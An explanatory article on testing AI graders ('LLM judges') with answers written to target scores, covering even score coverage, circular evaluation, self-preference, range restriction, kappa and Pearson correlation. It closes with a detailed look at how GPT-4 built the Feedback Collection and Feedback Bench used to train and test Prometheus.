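# Test answers written to target scores: even score coverage and circular evaluation of AI graders

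## How AI graders work and how they are tested

An LLM judge is a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, prompted or trained to score or compare answers, usually ones written by other language models. Developers turned to judges because human grading of open-ended text is slow and expensive, and because no answer key exists for a summary, an essay or a piece of advice. *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026), a guide to good practice, describes how judges are used to evaluate models, label data and train new models.

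AI graders make mistakes, so anyone who relies on one has to test it on answers with trusted scores. Ordinary model output includes plenty of good answers but few bad or middling ones. One remedy is to have a language model fill the gaps by writing an answer for each missing score on the scale. This is cheap, but it can fail in ways that are hard to notice, because language models then both write the test answers and grade them.

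### What a judge does

Most scoring judges carry out what Kim, Suk and colleagues (2024), in *Prometheus 2*, call direct assessment. The judge receives an instruction, an answer to it and a rubric, which is a written criterion with a description of what earns each score. Often it also receives a reference answer that would earn full marks. It returns written feedback and a whole number from 1 to 5. (The main alternative, pairwise ranking, gives the judge two answers and asks which is better.)

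Kim, Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Prometheus*, give a small example. The instruction asks for an explanation of photosynthesis that a middle school student could understand. The rubric asks, "Can the model's response be understood by a non-expert in the subject?" Its five levels, slightly shortened, are these:

| Score | What earns it |
|---|---|
| 1 | Full of jargon; a non-expert cannot follow it |
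| 2 | Some explanation, but still heavy reliance on jargon |
| 3 | Somewhat clear, but a non-expert could still struggle |
| 4 | Mostly clear, with only a few complex terms |
| 5 | Completely clear, with no reliance on jargon |

The answer opens by describing photosynthesis as "a biochemical reaction", gives the chemical formulas for water, carbon dioxide and glucose, mentions chlorophyll and chloroplasts without explaining either, and ends with a plain one-sentence summary. Prometheus, a model that Kim and colleagues trained for grading, scores the answer 3, with feedback that it is generally understandable but leaves terms unexplained and lacks concrete analogies.

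An AI grader's scores depend on its prompt as well as its model. In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) reversed the rubric to run from 5 down to 1 and changed nothing else. Between 20% and 24% of the scores from OpenAI's GPT-4o changed, depending on the data set. A test result therefore applies to one combination of model, prompt and rubric, and may not hold when any of them changes.

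### Judge validation

Judge validation measures how well a judge's scores match a trusted standard. The tester collects answers, assigns each a trusted score, has the judge score the same answers, and compares the two sets of scores.

Producing the trusted scores takes the most work in testing an AI grader. In the essay-scoring study *Using Evidence-Centered Design to Guide Prompt Engineering in Measurement* (2026), two trained raters used a shared rubric to score each of nearly 15,000 pieces of school writing from 0 to 4. They gave the same score about 91% of the time, so an AI judge that falls a little short of perfect agreement may be no worse than a second rater. Smaller projects use fewer human scores. For *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), a study of how models handle questions of cause and effect, an AI judge scored 480 answers, and the author, an econometrician, rescored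 some of them without seeing the judge's results. The rescored answers all came from one model under one condition, which the author acknowledges as a limitation.

Three measures of the match turn up again and again. Exact agreement is the share of answers on which the judge's score equals the trusted score. Pearson correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, measures how closely the judge's scores rise and fall with the trusted ones along a straight line. Cohen's kappa is agreement corrected for chance, so that 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than luck would produce. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, give the formula for kappa:

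κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the agreement expected if both raters gave each score at their usual rates regardless of the answers. Unweighted kappa treats a one-point disagreement the same as a four-point one.

Correlation can be perfect even when exact agreement is no better than chance. *Prompt perturbation and fraction facilitation sometimes strengthen Large Language Model scores* (2025) describes an invented case in which human experts give four research articles 4, 3, 2 and 1 stars. A judge scores each article five times. Its averages are 3.2, 3.0, 2.8 and 2.6, and its most frequent score is 3 for every article. The averages have a Pearson correlation of exactly 1 with the human scores, because each one-star drop in the human score comes with a 0.2 drop in the judge's average. The most frequent scores match the human scores for only one article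 in four, and kappa is 0, because a judge that always answered 3 would match the one three-star article regardless of what the articles said. Someone could use this judge to rank articles, but not to screen out one-star articles.

Correlation also depends on how widely scores vary in the test set, so a correlation from one set does not transfer directly to another. Chehbouni and colleagues point out that a good match on any of these measures shows only that the judge's scores track one chosen reference, which is a single aspect of validity; a full assessment would also consider the consequences of using the scores.

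### Why ordinary answers make a poor test

The easiest test set to collect is a sample of answers that models already produce. *Build an expert judge*, part of Google's Chrome for Developers guidance for programmers, warns against this with a simple example. If 90% of the test answers deserve a pass, a judge that always outputs "pass" agrees with the human labels 90% of the time, but it catches no bad answers and its kappa (agreement beyond chance) is 0.

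*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 language models as judges of feedback on student code. Language models wrote the feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high school students, and people marked the feedback from six of the models as valid or invalid. Only about 7.5% of it was invalid. Most of the judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback, but they typically rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. A judge with exactly those two rates would agree with people on about 91% of items, which is lower than the 92.5% it would reach by approving everything.

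A larger sample of the same kind would eventually contain enough bad items, but labelling it would take a lot of work. At 7.5%, people would have to read more than 1,300 pieces of feedback to find 100 invalid ones, and labelling the output of five models took Jain and colleagues an estimated 200 person-hours. The models that wrote the feedback are also old by now, and better ones presumably make fewer mistakes. A five-level rubric makes the shortage worse because the few flawed answers have to fill four levels. Using a judge to find weak answers in a large pool would not help much. Judges' own ratings bunch near the top of the scale, according to *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), and rejected answers score only slightly below preferred ones.

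So testers build the set deliberately. Chehbouni and colleagues recommend combining a random sample with difficult cases. Chrome for Developers' *Set up a basic judge model (part 2)*, another Google guide, suggests about 10 passing and 20 failing examples, with failures that range from obvious to subtle. The guide allows a language model to write the examples, which the team then labels by hand.

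In score-targeted generation, the tester prompts a model, called the generator, to write an answer that deserves a stated score. Repeating this for every score gives even score coverage, meaning the test set has about the same number of answers at each score. Kim and colleagues built the first large data set of this kind for *Prometheus*, and later tools have automated the work.

*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes one such tool, from the RAND Corporation, a US research institute. For each source answer, the software tracks which score levels it has filled. To fill an empty level, it prompts the generator with existing examples at that score and asks for a new one. A second model, the validator, then scores the new text. If that score misses the target, the software tries again at a higher temperature, which makes the model's choice of words more random.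 The software also compares each new text with the originals to limit near copies. People can optionally review the items and their labels.

### The target score and the deserved score

Every answer made this way has a target score, which is the score named in the generator's instructions. Its deserved score is the one that competent people applying the rubric would agree on. The two can differ. For example, a fluent model may be bad at writing convincingly poor answers, or may write much the same text for a 3 as for a 4. Competent people will also disagree about some answers, which makes the deserved scores of those answers slightly uncertain.

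The photosynthesis answer shows how easily a target score can be mistaken for a judgement. GPT-4 wrote the answer under instructions to produce one worth a given score, along with feedback justifying that score. Its feedback ends with the exact sentence that the instructions prescribe for a target of 3, so the 3 attached to this answer was probably the target GPT-4 was given, not anyone's assessment of the answer. The score is reasonable, but a strict teacher could defend a 2 because the answer uses a lot of jargon for a twelve-year-old reader.

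Because an answer's target score can differ from the score it deserves, a flawed judge can look better than a perfect one when both are validated against the targets. Suppose one answer in five misses its target. A perfect judge, which gives every answer the score it deserves, will match only 80% of the targets. A judge that makes the same errors as the generator will match all of them.

### Three routes to circularity

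An evaluation is circular when its items or correct answers depend on the same model, or kind of model, as the one being tested. *DoGMaTiQ* (2026), which concerns the automatic grading of reports, notes that this can happen unintentionally through a shared underlying model or even just a similar prompt. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) separate the bias a model introduces by writing a test from the bias it introduces by judging the results, and call the case where one model does both "LLM-as-a-benchmark". They consider tests that rank models. Validating a judge also requires correct scores, and the way these are produced can be another source of circularity.

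The evaluation becomes circular when the tester takes the target score as the truth and the judge shares the generator's standard of quality. If both models associate a 5 with confident, well-organised prose, they will agree on answers written that way whether or not the rubric rewards those qualities. Shared habits of style make this more likely. *RealMath-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of real students' mathematics, argues that model-written answers have a style and many faults that are already familiar to today's judges. Prometheus, for example, learned to grade from answers, feedback and scores that GPT-4 had written, and then gave GPT-4's photosynthesis answer the score that GPT-4 had apparently aimed for.

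A test can also become circular when a judge selects its items. A validator that discards every answer whose score misses the target removes some real failures of the generator. It also removes the borderline answers that a judge is most likely to get wrong, and keeps those that similar models can score easily. If the validator and the judge are the same model with the same prompt and no randomness, the judge will match the target score on every remaining answer. Human review of the remaining answers does not fix this, because the reviewers never see the discarded ones. In the experiments by Dev and colleagues, Google's Gemini 3 Pro checked the generated items, and the older Gemini 2.5 Pro was one of the judges tested on them.

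The remaining route is self-preference, a judge's tendency to score its own text, or text from its own model family, higher than the quality warrants. A model family is models from one developer that share training data or descent. In *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, for instance, Claude Opus 4.7 judged a set of answers that included its own. Self-preference is hard to measure because a strong model's answers may really be better. *Who Judges Matters* (2026), on preferences within model families, stresses the need to adjust for quality. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), on medical answers, addresses this by holding the answer fixed and comparing the judge's ranking of it with the rankings from a panel of outside judges.

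An AI judge's preference for answers from its own model family distorts a validation differently depending on who wrote the test answers. If they all come from the judge's family and the judge raises every score by the same amount, exact agreement falls but the Pearson correlation doesn't change. If the judge's family wrote only the good answers and people wrote the bad ones, the preference widens the gap between their scores and can make the judge seem better at telling good answers from bad ones than it is. Using a judge from another family avoids this distortion but doesn't correct target scores that were wrong.

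## What an even spread of scores changes, worked on school essays

School essays make a good worked example because trained people have scored many of them on short, fixed scales, and because some scores rarely occur. In *Evaluating AI-Generated Essays with GRE Analytical Writing Assessment*, Zhong, Hao and colleagues (2024) had ten language models write 2,000 essays for the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), an American admissions test for postgraduate study. The exam's own expert raters scored them from 0 to 6 without knowing that machines had written any of them. Six models averaged between 4 and 5, and three older open models averaged just under 4. Only one of the 1,800 essays from those nine models scored below 3. The tenth model, an early version of Meta's Llama that had not been trained to act as an assistant, averaged 1.82. A tester could fill the bottom of the scale with essays like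 Llama's, but an AI grader could then do well by detecting Llama's style rather than judging the quality of the writing.

A more extreme result deserves less trust because the evaluation was circular. In *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP*, Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 both write and grade 20 essays for Estonia's twelfth-grade exam, and 19 of them received the full 27 points. On 764 real student essays, the same grader with the same prompt gave about 4.3 points more on average than the human graders did. Full marks appeared only seven times in one set of human scores and twice in the other. GPT-4.1's essays may well be good, since its instructions spelled out what the rubric rewards, but these scores can't establish that.

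Students' essays bunch as well, though not always in the same place. In a public set of 17,307 argumentative essays scored from 1 to 6, the most common score is 3, and only 5.6% earned a 5 and 0.9% a 6, as Hua, Jiao and Wang (2025), in *Exploration of Summarization by Generative Language Models to Enhance Automated Scoring*, report. Another much-used set, ASAP Set 1, is short of weak essays instead. It holds 1,783 essays by American eighth-graders about the effects of computers, and Kundu and Barbosa (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Good Essay Graders?*, describe how two human raters graded them from 1 to 6. The approximate share of essays at each score appears in a grading prompt that Chopra, Shankar and colleagues (2026), in *Who's Keeping Score?*, used while testing Attune, their tool for adjusting AI scoring:

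| Score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of student essays | 2% | 2% | 10% | 52% | 28% | 6% |
| Essays in a random sample of 300 | 6 | 6 | 30 | 156 | 84 | 18 |
| Essays in an even set of 300 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The student essays have a mean score of 4.2 and a variance (the average squared distance from the mean) of 0.84. An even spread over the six scores has a mean of 3.5 and a variance of 2.92.

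### Why the same judge correlates better on an even set

A hypothetical judge gives each essay its deserved score plus an error. V is the variance of the deserved scores in the test set, and E is the variance of the error. In this example, the tester knows the deserved scores exactly, and the judge's error averages zero and has the same variance at every deserved score. The judge can also give fractional scores and scores beyond either end of the scale.

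The judge's scores then have a variance of V + E. Their covariance with the deserved scores is simply V, because an error unrelated to the deserved score adds nothing to it. The Pearson correlation is the covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations:

r = V / √(V × (V + E)) = √(V / (V + E))

If the judge's error variance E is 0.84, its typical miss is about 0.92 points. On the random sample of student essays, r = √(0.84 / 1.68) = 0.71. On the even set, r = √(2.92 / 3.76) = 0.88, although the judge's errors are the same size. For r to reach 0.88 on the random sample, the error variance would have to fall from 0.84 to 0.24.

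An error of this size is realistic. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) tested 11 AI judges on 350 essays from ASAP Set 1, and the most accurate judge had a typical (root-mean-square) error of 0.85 points. The two human raters differed by 0.63 points on the same measure.

The assumption that errors are as likely to be too high as too low at every score is less realistic. On this essay set, all 11 judges compressed the scale, meaning they were harsher on strong essays than on weak ones. Chance errors in human scores can make judges seem to compress the scale when they don't, because an essay that one rater overrated by chance will look underrated by everyone else. To avoid this, Sunkavalli sorted the essays by the first rater's score and compared the judges with the second rater.

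The formula can allow for compression. If the judge's average score rises by only b points for each extra point deserved, then

r = √(b²V / (b²V + E))

With b = 0.75 and the same error variance, the correlations fall to 0.60 on the random sample and 0.81 on the even set, so the gap between them remains. Sunkavalli found no compression on a second essay set and the reverse on a third, so an estimate of b from one kind of essay may not apply to another.

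The judges were also harsh overall, which correlation does not measure. On ASAP Set 1, their average scores were about 0.5 to 2.1 points below the human average.

Statisticians call the effect of a narrow spread of scores "range restriction". Yannakoudakis and Cummins (2015), in *Evaluating the performance of Automated Text Scoring systems*, warned essay-scoring researchers about it. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, shows how large the effect can be for a related statistic, the Kuder–Richardson coefficient, which measures how consistently the items on a checklist separate good answers from bad ones. Zhu had Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 mark short science answers against ten-item checklists and found that 4.72% of its verdicts were wrong. When Zhu simulated a judge with that error rate on test sets of varying spread, the coefficient was 0.01 on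 the narrowest set and 0.68 on the widest.

Rankings of models show the effect too. In *The Progress Illusion*, Xu, Gaur and colleagues (2025) examined AlpacaEval, an automatic ranking in which an AI judge compares each model's answers with those of a reference model. They measured how well it agreed with human votes using Kendall's tau, which depends on how many pairs of models two rankings put in the same order. Tau was 0.87 across all the models, but only 0.20 among pairs that AlpacaEval scored less than two points apart. Developers mostly use such rankings to compare versions of a model that differ by about that much, so the lower figure is more relevant to them.

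Deliberately widening the range of scores may instead have raised the correlation between human and AI ratings in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), a study of personality-like traits. The paper reports a correlation of 0.78 for one trait, guardedness, on 300 samples drawn from the low, middle and high thirds of the AI judges' scores. The correlation was 0.63 when the judges' averages came from all 2,500 samples. The paper warns that the wider range helped raise the first figure, but people rated only the 300, so the second figure also compares ratings of different sets of samples.

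A low correlation on a set with a narrow range of scores is therefore weak evidence against a judge. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), an AI judge and 16 human experts scored how actionable advice was, and the correlation between their scores was not statistically significant. Both had given nearly everything close to the top score, so there was little variation to correlate.

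The correlation of 0.71 describes how well the judge orders a typical batch of student essays, and 0.88 describes how well it orders essays from across the whole scale, so neither is the judge's true correlation. If a tester reports V alongside r, readers can convert one correlation into the other, because E = V × (1/r² − 1). The typical error, 0.92 points in this example, is easier to compare across test sets, provided the judge errs by similar amounts at every score.

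### More answers at the rare scores

The main advantage of an even set is that it has enough answers at every score to show where a judge fails. Suppose the judge gives the right score to 80% of the essays that deserve a 1. The standard error of a measured accuracy p on n independent essays is √(p(1 − p)/n). The random sample has only six essays that deserve a 1, so the standard error is 0.16 and the measured accuracy could easily be anywhere from 50% to 100%. The even set has 50, which reduces the standard error to 0.06.

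Finding 50 student essays at score 1 by random sampling would take about 2,500 essays, and all of ASAP Set 1 contains only about 36 at that score. The even set has more essays at the rare scores but fewer at the common ones. At score 4, the number falls from 156 to 50, and the standard error rises from 0.03 to 0.06.

Fifty generated essays may also carry less information than fifty essays by different students. Zhong and colleagues found that essays that one model wrote for the same prompt generally shared more wording than students' essays did. If a generator writes nearly the same bad essay 50 times, the judge will probably get them all right or all wrong, and the true standard error will be much larger than 0.06.

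Accuracy at each score matters because an average can hide a range of scores where the grader is less accurate. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) compared AI scores with participants' own ratings of 64 emotional-support conversations. The overall rank correlation was a moderate 0.40. Splitting the scores into bands showed that the AI judges were most useful for ranking supporters in the upper half of the scale and least useful for ranking poor ones. The paper advises treating a comparison between two low-scoring models as inconclusive without further testing.

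### Reweighting to real essays

A judge's average accuracy on an even set is not the accuracy to expect on ordinary essays, because the even set gives rare scores far more weight. To correct for this, the tester multiplies the accuracy at each score by that score's share of real essays and adds up the results. Here is a constructed judge that does best on middling essays:

| Deserved score | Accuracy on the even set | Share of student essays | Contribution |
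|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 60% | 2% | 1.2% |
| 3 | 70% | 10% | 7.0% |
| 4 | 80% | 52% | 41.6% |
| 5 | 70% | 28% | 19.6% |
| 6 | 50% | 6% | 3.0% |
| Overall | 63.3% (plain average) | 100% | 73.4% |

The judge gets 63% of the even set right but should get about 73% of ordinary student essays right. The 73% estimate, which comes from reweighting the even set, has a standard error of 3.5 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for a random sample of 300. The random sample is therefore better for a tester who needs only the overall accuracy. The even set is worth using when the tester also wants to know how accurately the judge grades essays with rare scores.

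Reweighting matters just as much to someone deciding whether to believe a score. Suppose a simpler judge is right 80% of the time at every score. Its errors are always one point, half too high and half too low, except at the ends of the scale, where only one direction is possible. In the even set, it gives a 6 to 40 essays that deserve a 6 and to five that deserve a 5, so 89% of its 6s are correct. Among real student essays, 5s are almost five times as common as 6s, so only 63% of its 6s would be correct.

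Reweighting assumes that the test answers at each score are as easy to grade as real answers at that score. This may not hold when a model writes the test answers. E-rater, the automated scorer from ETS, the company behind the GRE, agrees well with people on human essays. But Zhong and colleagues report that it gave essays from the early Llama model an average of 4.04, while human raters gave them 1.82. Correct proportions would not have fixed an error like that. Reweighting also assumes that each answer deserves its label, and checking that requires human marking.

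### What happens to kappa

Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance, which depends on the spread of scores. Yannakoudakis and Cummins give an example in which a scoring system correctly passes or fails 80 of 100 essays. If 50 of the essays deserve a pass, kappa is 0.60. If 80 deserve a pass, kappa is 0.49, because two raters who mostly say "pass" will often agree by chance.

When six scores appear equally often, chance agreement is exactly one in six, no matter how often the judge gives each score. Chance agreement is usually much higher on the student essays, because more than half of them deserve a 4. The judge that is right 80% of the time at every score has a kappa of 0.76 on the even set and 0.70 on the student essays.

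Kappa doesn't always rise on an even set, though. If each of the misses by the judge in the table lands one point closer to 4 than the deserved score, and missed 4s split equally between 3 and 5, the judge's kappa is 0.56 on the even set and 0.58 on student essays. Its exact agreement is ten percentage points higher on the student essays, but higher chance agreement cancels nearly all of that gain. To calculate kappa, a tester needs the full table of deserved scores against the judge's scores, because accuracy at each score doesn't show which wrong scores the judge gave.

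Essay researchers often use quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises each miss by the square of its size. *Empirical Comparison of Encoder-Based Language Models and Feature-Based Supervised Machine Learning Approaches* (2026) describes it as less sensitive to skewed scores than simpler measures. Yannakoudakis and Cummins say that weighting doesn't solve the problem, and the constructed example supports them. For the judge that is right 80% of the time, weighted kappa is 0.96 on the even set and 0.89 on student essays, a gap about as large as before. Yannakoudakis and Cummins also discuss the Brennan–Prediger coefficient, which always sets chance agreement at one divided by the number of possible scores. On a perfectly even test set, it equals unweighted kappa.

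When nearly all answers get the same score, kappa can become almost meaningless. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), on extracting legal reasoning from court decisions, reports 78.6% exact agreement on one quality, with every pair of ratings within one point, but a kappa of −0.11. On another measure, where the values were well spread, weighted kappa was 0.85 or higher.

A large gap between exact agreement and kappa can also have a cause other than skew. On MT-Bench, a set of paired answers with human preferences, Norman and colleagues found a gap of 34 to 41 percentage points for each of 21 judges. They say the gap is this large because the balance between the three possible labels (first answer better, second better, tie) raises chance agreement. But balance lowers chance agreement, to only 33% when the three labels are equally common. Their best judge had exact agreement of 0.849 and a kappa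 of 0.511, which would require chance agreement of 69% if both figures covered the same comparisons. A likelier explanation is that their exact agreement leaves out every comparison that people called a tie.

### When the judge shares the generator's errors

All these calculations treat the trusted scores as correct. Another constructed example shows how much it can matter when a language model supplied those scores and the judge shares its errors. Suppose true quality has a variance of 2 across the test answers, the same as an even spread over a five-point scale. Each model family also has a bias, with a variance of 0.5, that makes all its models overrate some of the same answers and underrate others, perhaps because they reward confident prose. Each model also has private errors with a variance of 0.25. Assume that quality, the biases of different families and the private errors are all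 uncorrelated.

The generator's scores and any such judge's scores then each have a variance of 2 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 2.75. Their covariance is 2.5 if the judge is from the generator's family, because the scores share both quality and bias, and 2 if the judge is from another family, because they share only quality.

| Judge | Correlation with the generator's scores | Correlation with true quality |
|---|---|---|
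| Same family | 2.5 / 2.75 = 0.91 | √(2 / 2.75) = 0.85 |
| Another family, equally biased | 2 / 2.75 = 0.73 | √(2 / 2.75) = 0.85 |
| Perfect | √(2 / 2.75) = 0.85 | 1.00 |

The two biased judges are equally good, but the one from the generator's family looks far better than the other, and even better than a perfect judge, so a tester choosing among the three on this evidence would pick the wrong one.

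An even spread of scores does not remove the problem. If the variance of quality were only 0.84, as in the student essays, the two biased judges' scores would correlate with the generator's at 0.84 and 0.53. Raising the variance to 2 narrows the gap between these correlations, but also raises the inflated one from 0.84 to 0.91.

The example probably overstates how independent the judge from another family is. If the two families' biases correlated at 0.5, that judge's scores would correlate with the generator's at 2.25 / 2.75 = 0.82, and part of that correlation would come from shared error. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), judges from two families, Llama and Qwen, correlated at 0.53 with each other but at only 0.28 and 0.34 with human ratings. Unrelated errors could produce those figures only if the human ratings correlated at about 0.42 with true quality. That is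 possible, but shared errors seem at least as likely.

The 14 judges that Jain and colleagues tested on feedback about student code also tended to fail on the same items. All 14 missed the same 26% of the invalid feedback, and all 14 caught the same 2%. Most of them caught less than a quarter of the invalid items, so if their errors had been unrelated, almost no item would have been caught by every judge. Presumably some mistakes were obvious to all of them and others were hard for all of them, which need not mean that they shared a preference for a particular style. The consequence for validation is similar, because agreement between models is weak evidence that they judged the hard items correctly.

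Even noisy human scores can put the judges back in the right order. Suppose people score the same test answers with errors that have a variance of 0.5 and are unrelated to either family's bias. Both biased judges then correlate with the human scores at 2 / √(2.75 × 2.5) = 0.76, and the perfect judge at √(2 / 2.5) = 0.89.

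## The Feedback Collection: 100,000 answers written to scores one to five

Researchers began writing answers to target scores on a large scale in 2023 with the Feedback Collection, which Kim and colleagues used to train Prometheus. They wanted an open model that could grade answers against any rubric a user supplied. GPT-4 could already grade this way, but OpenAI could change it at any time, and using it to evaluate four kinds of model at four sizes on 1,000 test items could cost more than $2,000.

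Bad answers are scarce in training data for graders, just as they are in test data. FLASK, a set of answers from 15 language models, had so many 5s that Kim and colleagues got only 30,000 training examples from its 67,500 answers after evening out the scores. For Prometheus, they had GPT-4 write the answers instead. As far as they knew, nobody had used GPT-4 to write poor and middling answers before.

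Newer models have since replaced Prometheus, which was built on Meta's Llama 2. Prometheus 2 followed in 2024, and *M-Prometheus* (Pombal, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) introduced a multilingual successor. By then general-purpose models had caught up. On RewardBench, where a judge picks the better of two answers, Pombal and colleagues measured 72% accuracy for the smaller Prometheus 2 and 78% for Qwen2.5-7B, a model of the same size with no special training as a grader. Researchers now use Prometheus 2 mainly for comparison. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), a test of judges that grade AI agents' use of software tools, includes it as the specialist baseline, but it needs four calls per item because it can grade only one criterion at a time. The data set has lasted better than the models, and researchers still train on it, test with it and copy the way Kim and colleagues made it.

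### How GPT-4 wrote the answers

Kim and colleagues first wrote 50 rubrics by hand. To reach 1,000, they repeatedly showed GPT-4 four of these, chosen at random, and asked it to write another. They also had it paraphrase the new rubrics so that Prometheus would not depend on particular wording. For each rubric, GPT-4 then wrote 20 instructions of the kind a user might type, each with a reference answer that should earn a 5.

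Finally, GPT-4 wrote five answers to each instruction, one for each target score from 1 to 5, with an explanation of each score. The answer written to score 5 is separate from the reference answer. The dataset has 20,000 instructions and 100,000 answers, 20,000 for each target score. GPT-4 wrote everything except the 50 original rubrics.

In early trials, GPT-4 produced all the parts at once, and the answers for different scores were much alike. Kim and colleagues got better results by splitting the work into steps, with a separate request for each answer and its explanation. But each request includes the reference answer and not the answers already written for other scores, so nothing in the procedure ensures that an answer written for a 3 is better than one written for a 2.

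They then checked that the rubrics differed from one another, that the descriptions of the five scores grew steadily more positive, and that answers with different target scores had similar lengths. These checks are useful, but an answer can pass all of them without deserving its target score.

### What each instruction in the prompt prevents

Each request to GPT-4 contains the user's instruction, the rubric, the reference answer and the target score. The prompt also sets rules for the answer. Most of these rules remove clues that would let a grader guess the target score without applying the rubric.

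The reference answer gives GPT-4 a fixed example of a 5. Without it, GPT-4 would have to generate its own standard for a 5 each time, and two answers might differ in how the task was interpreted rather than in quality.

GPT-4 must also write the same number of sentences as the reference answer. Without this rule, a model tends to make good answers longer than bad ones, and a grader could then do well by counting words. Kim and colleagues found the rule crucial for keeping lengths even, and most answers in the Feedback Collection are about 200 tokens (words or pieces of words) long, whatever their target score.

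Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) used the same rule in *Prometheus-Vision*, where GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, wrote 150,000 answers about pictures. They report that answer lengths were evenly distributed across the five scores and averaged 417 words overall. They show the distribution in a plot but don't give the average for each score, so small differences could remain.

Real weak answers are often short because the writer left something out, and a set made under an equal-length rule will contain few of those. The rule also works badly for rubrics that reward brevity, because a rambling answer that deserves a 1 still has to be about as long as the concise reference answer.

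Another rule is that the rubric, not length, must determine an answer's quality. This should discourage GPT-4 from making an answer bad in ways the rubric doesn't cover. If the rubric is about clarity for non-experts, an answer with a target of 2 should be full of jargon but otherwise sound. If the answer were also full of factual errors, a judge that only checked facts would score it correctly for the wrong reason.

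The last rule forbids GPT-4 from stating the rubric's keywords in the answer. Otherwise, GPT-4 might write how much it empathises with the user in an answer meant to score high on empathy, and a judge could find the high-scoring answers by looking for that word.

### A test with targets as the correct scores

Kim and colleagues used the same procedure to make a test set, Feedback Bench, with new instructions. One part reuses the training rubrics, and the other has 50 new rubrics. The correct score for each answer is the score it was written to receive.

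They also tested judges on real answers from other models, using prompts from Vicuna Bench, MT Bench and FLASK. There the correct score is the one that GPT-4-0613, the June 2023 version of GPT-4, gave after reading the answer. The same version wrote the answers in Feedback Bench. These are the Pearson correlations with the correct scores:

| Judge | Feedback Bench, new rubrics (target scores) | Vicuna Bench (GPT-4's scores) | MT Bench (GPT-4's scores) | FLASK (GPT-4's scores) |
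|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-0613 | 0.74 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| Prometheus 13B | 0.86 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.42 |
| Llama 2 Chat 13B | 0.45 | 0.21 | −0.02 | 0.27 |

The top row compares GPT-4 with itself. When it scored the same real answers twice, the two sets of scores correlated at 0.84 to 0.95. Its scores for the answers it had written for Feedback Bench correlated with the target scores at only 0.74.

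Random variation in GPT-4's scoring explains little of this. If GPT-4 is as consistent on Feedback Bench as on the other sets, removing that variation would raise the correlation from 0.743 to between 0.76 and 0.81. This range comes from dividing 0.743 by the square root of GPT-4's correlation with itself. The spread of scores cannot be the reason either, because an even spread normally raises a correlation.

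Kim and colleagues attribute the lower figure to the difference between writing an answer for a given score and scoring an existing answer. The tasks do differ, but this doesn't tell us whether GPT-4 often missed its target when writing or misjudged answers that were on target. Either may have happened.

Results from later judges suggest that missed targets are a substantial part of the problem. *Prometheus 2* (Kim and colleagues) reports correlations with the Feedback Bench targets of 0.75 for GPT-4-1106, a later version of GPT-4, and 0.79 for Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. *CriticGen* (Du, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.75 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.74 for the newer Qwen3.5-4B. Only judges trained on the Feedback Collection do much better, with Prometheus 13B reaching 0.86 and the larger Prometheus 2 reaching 0.90.

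If nearly all the targets were right, Claude 3 Opus should beat a small model like Qwen2.5-7B by a wide margin. Their results are similar more likely because many targets are wrong, which limits how well any judge can do by applying the rubric. The trained judges can exceed that limit by learning what GPT-4 tends to write when it aims for a 2 or a 4. This evidence is indirect, though. Language models may misread the same answers, and differences between the two papers' test conditions may have affected the figures.

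Claude 3 Opus came slightly closer to GPT-4's targets than either version of GPT-4 did, so GPT-4 didn't benefit here from judging its own family's writing. The circularity in Feedback Bench comes from training and testing a judge on answers made the same way.

An experiment with Prometheus 7B shows how much a judge can learn from the answers without the rubric. On the new-rubric part of Feedback Bench, the model's correlation was 0.847 when it was trained with rubrics and 0.745 when it was trained without them. GPT-4-0613 scored about 0.745 with the rubric. Perhaps GPT-4 made its low-scoring answers worse in general ways that most rubrics would penalise. A version of Prometheus trained without reference answers reached only 0.626, so the model probably judges an answer partly by how far it falls short of the reference.

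### Why Prometheus does worse on real answers

Prometheus 13B's correlation drops from 0.86 on Feedback Bench to 0.47 on the other three sets. The tests differ in several ways, each of which could lower the correlation.

Kim and colleagues attribute the drop to unfamiliar material. Instructions in the Feedback Collection are long and detailed, such as a city planner's request for new ways to reduce traffic and air pollution, while those in the other sets are often as short as a request to explain quantum mechanics. A comparison model they trained on FLASK answers supports this explanation. It beat Prometheus on FLASK, 0.52 to 0.47, but did worse on Vicuna Bench and MT Bench.

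The spread of scores also changes. Feedback Bench was designed to have equal numbers of answers at each score, so its target scores have a variance of 2. Under the simple error model used for the essays in the previous section, a correlation of 0.86 implies an error variance of 0.70. For errors of the same size to produce a correlation of 0.47, the correct scores would need a variance of only 0.20, as they would if 72% of answers had one score and the other 28% had the next score up. The answers came from several models of differing ability, so GPT-4's scores probably varied more than that. A narrower spread may therefore explain part of the drop, but probably not all of it.

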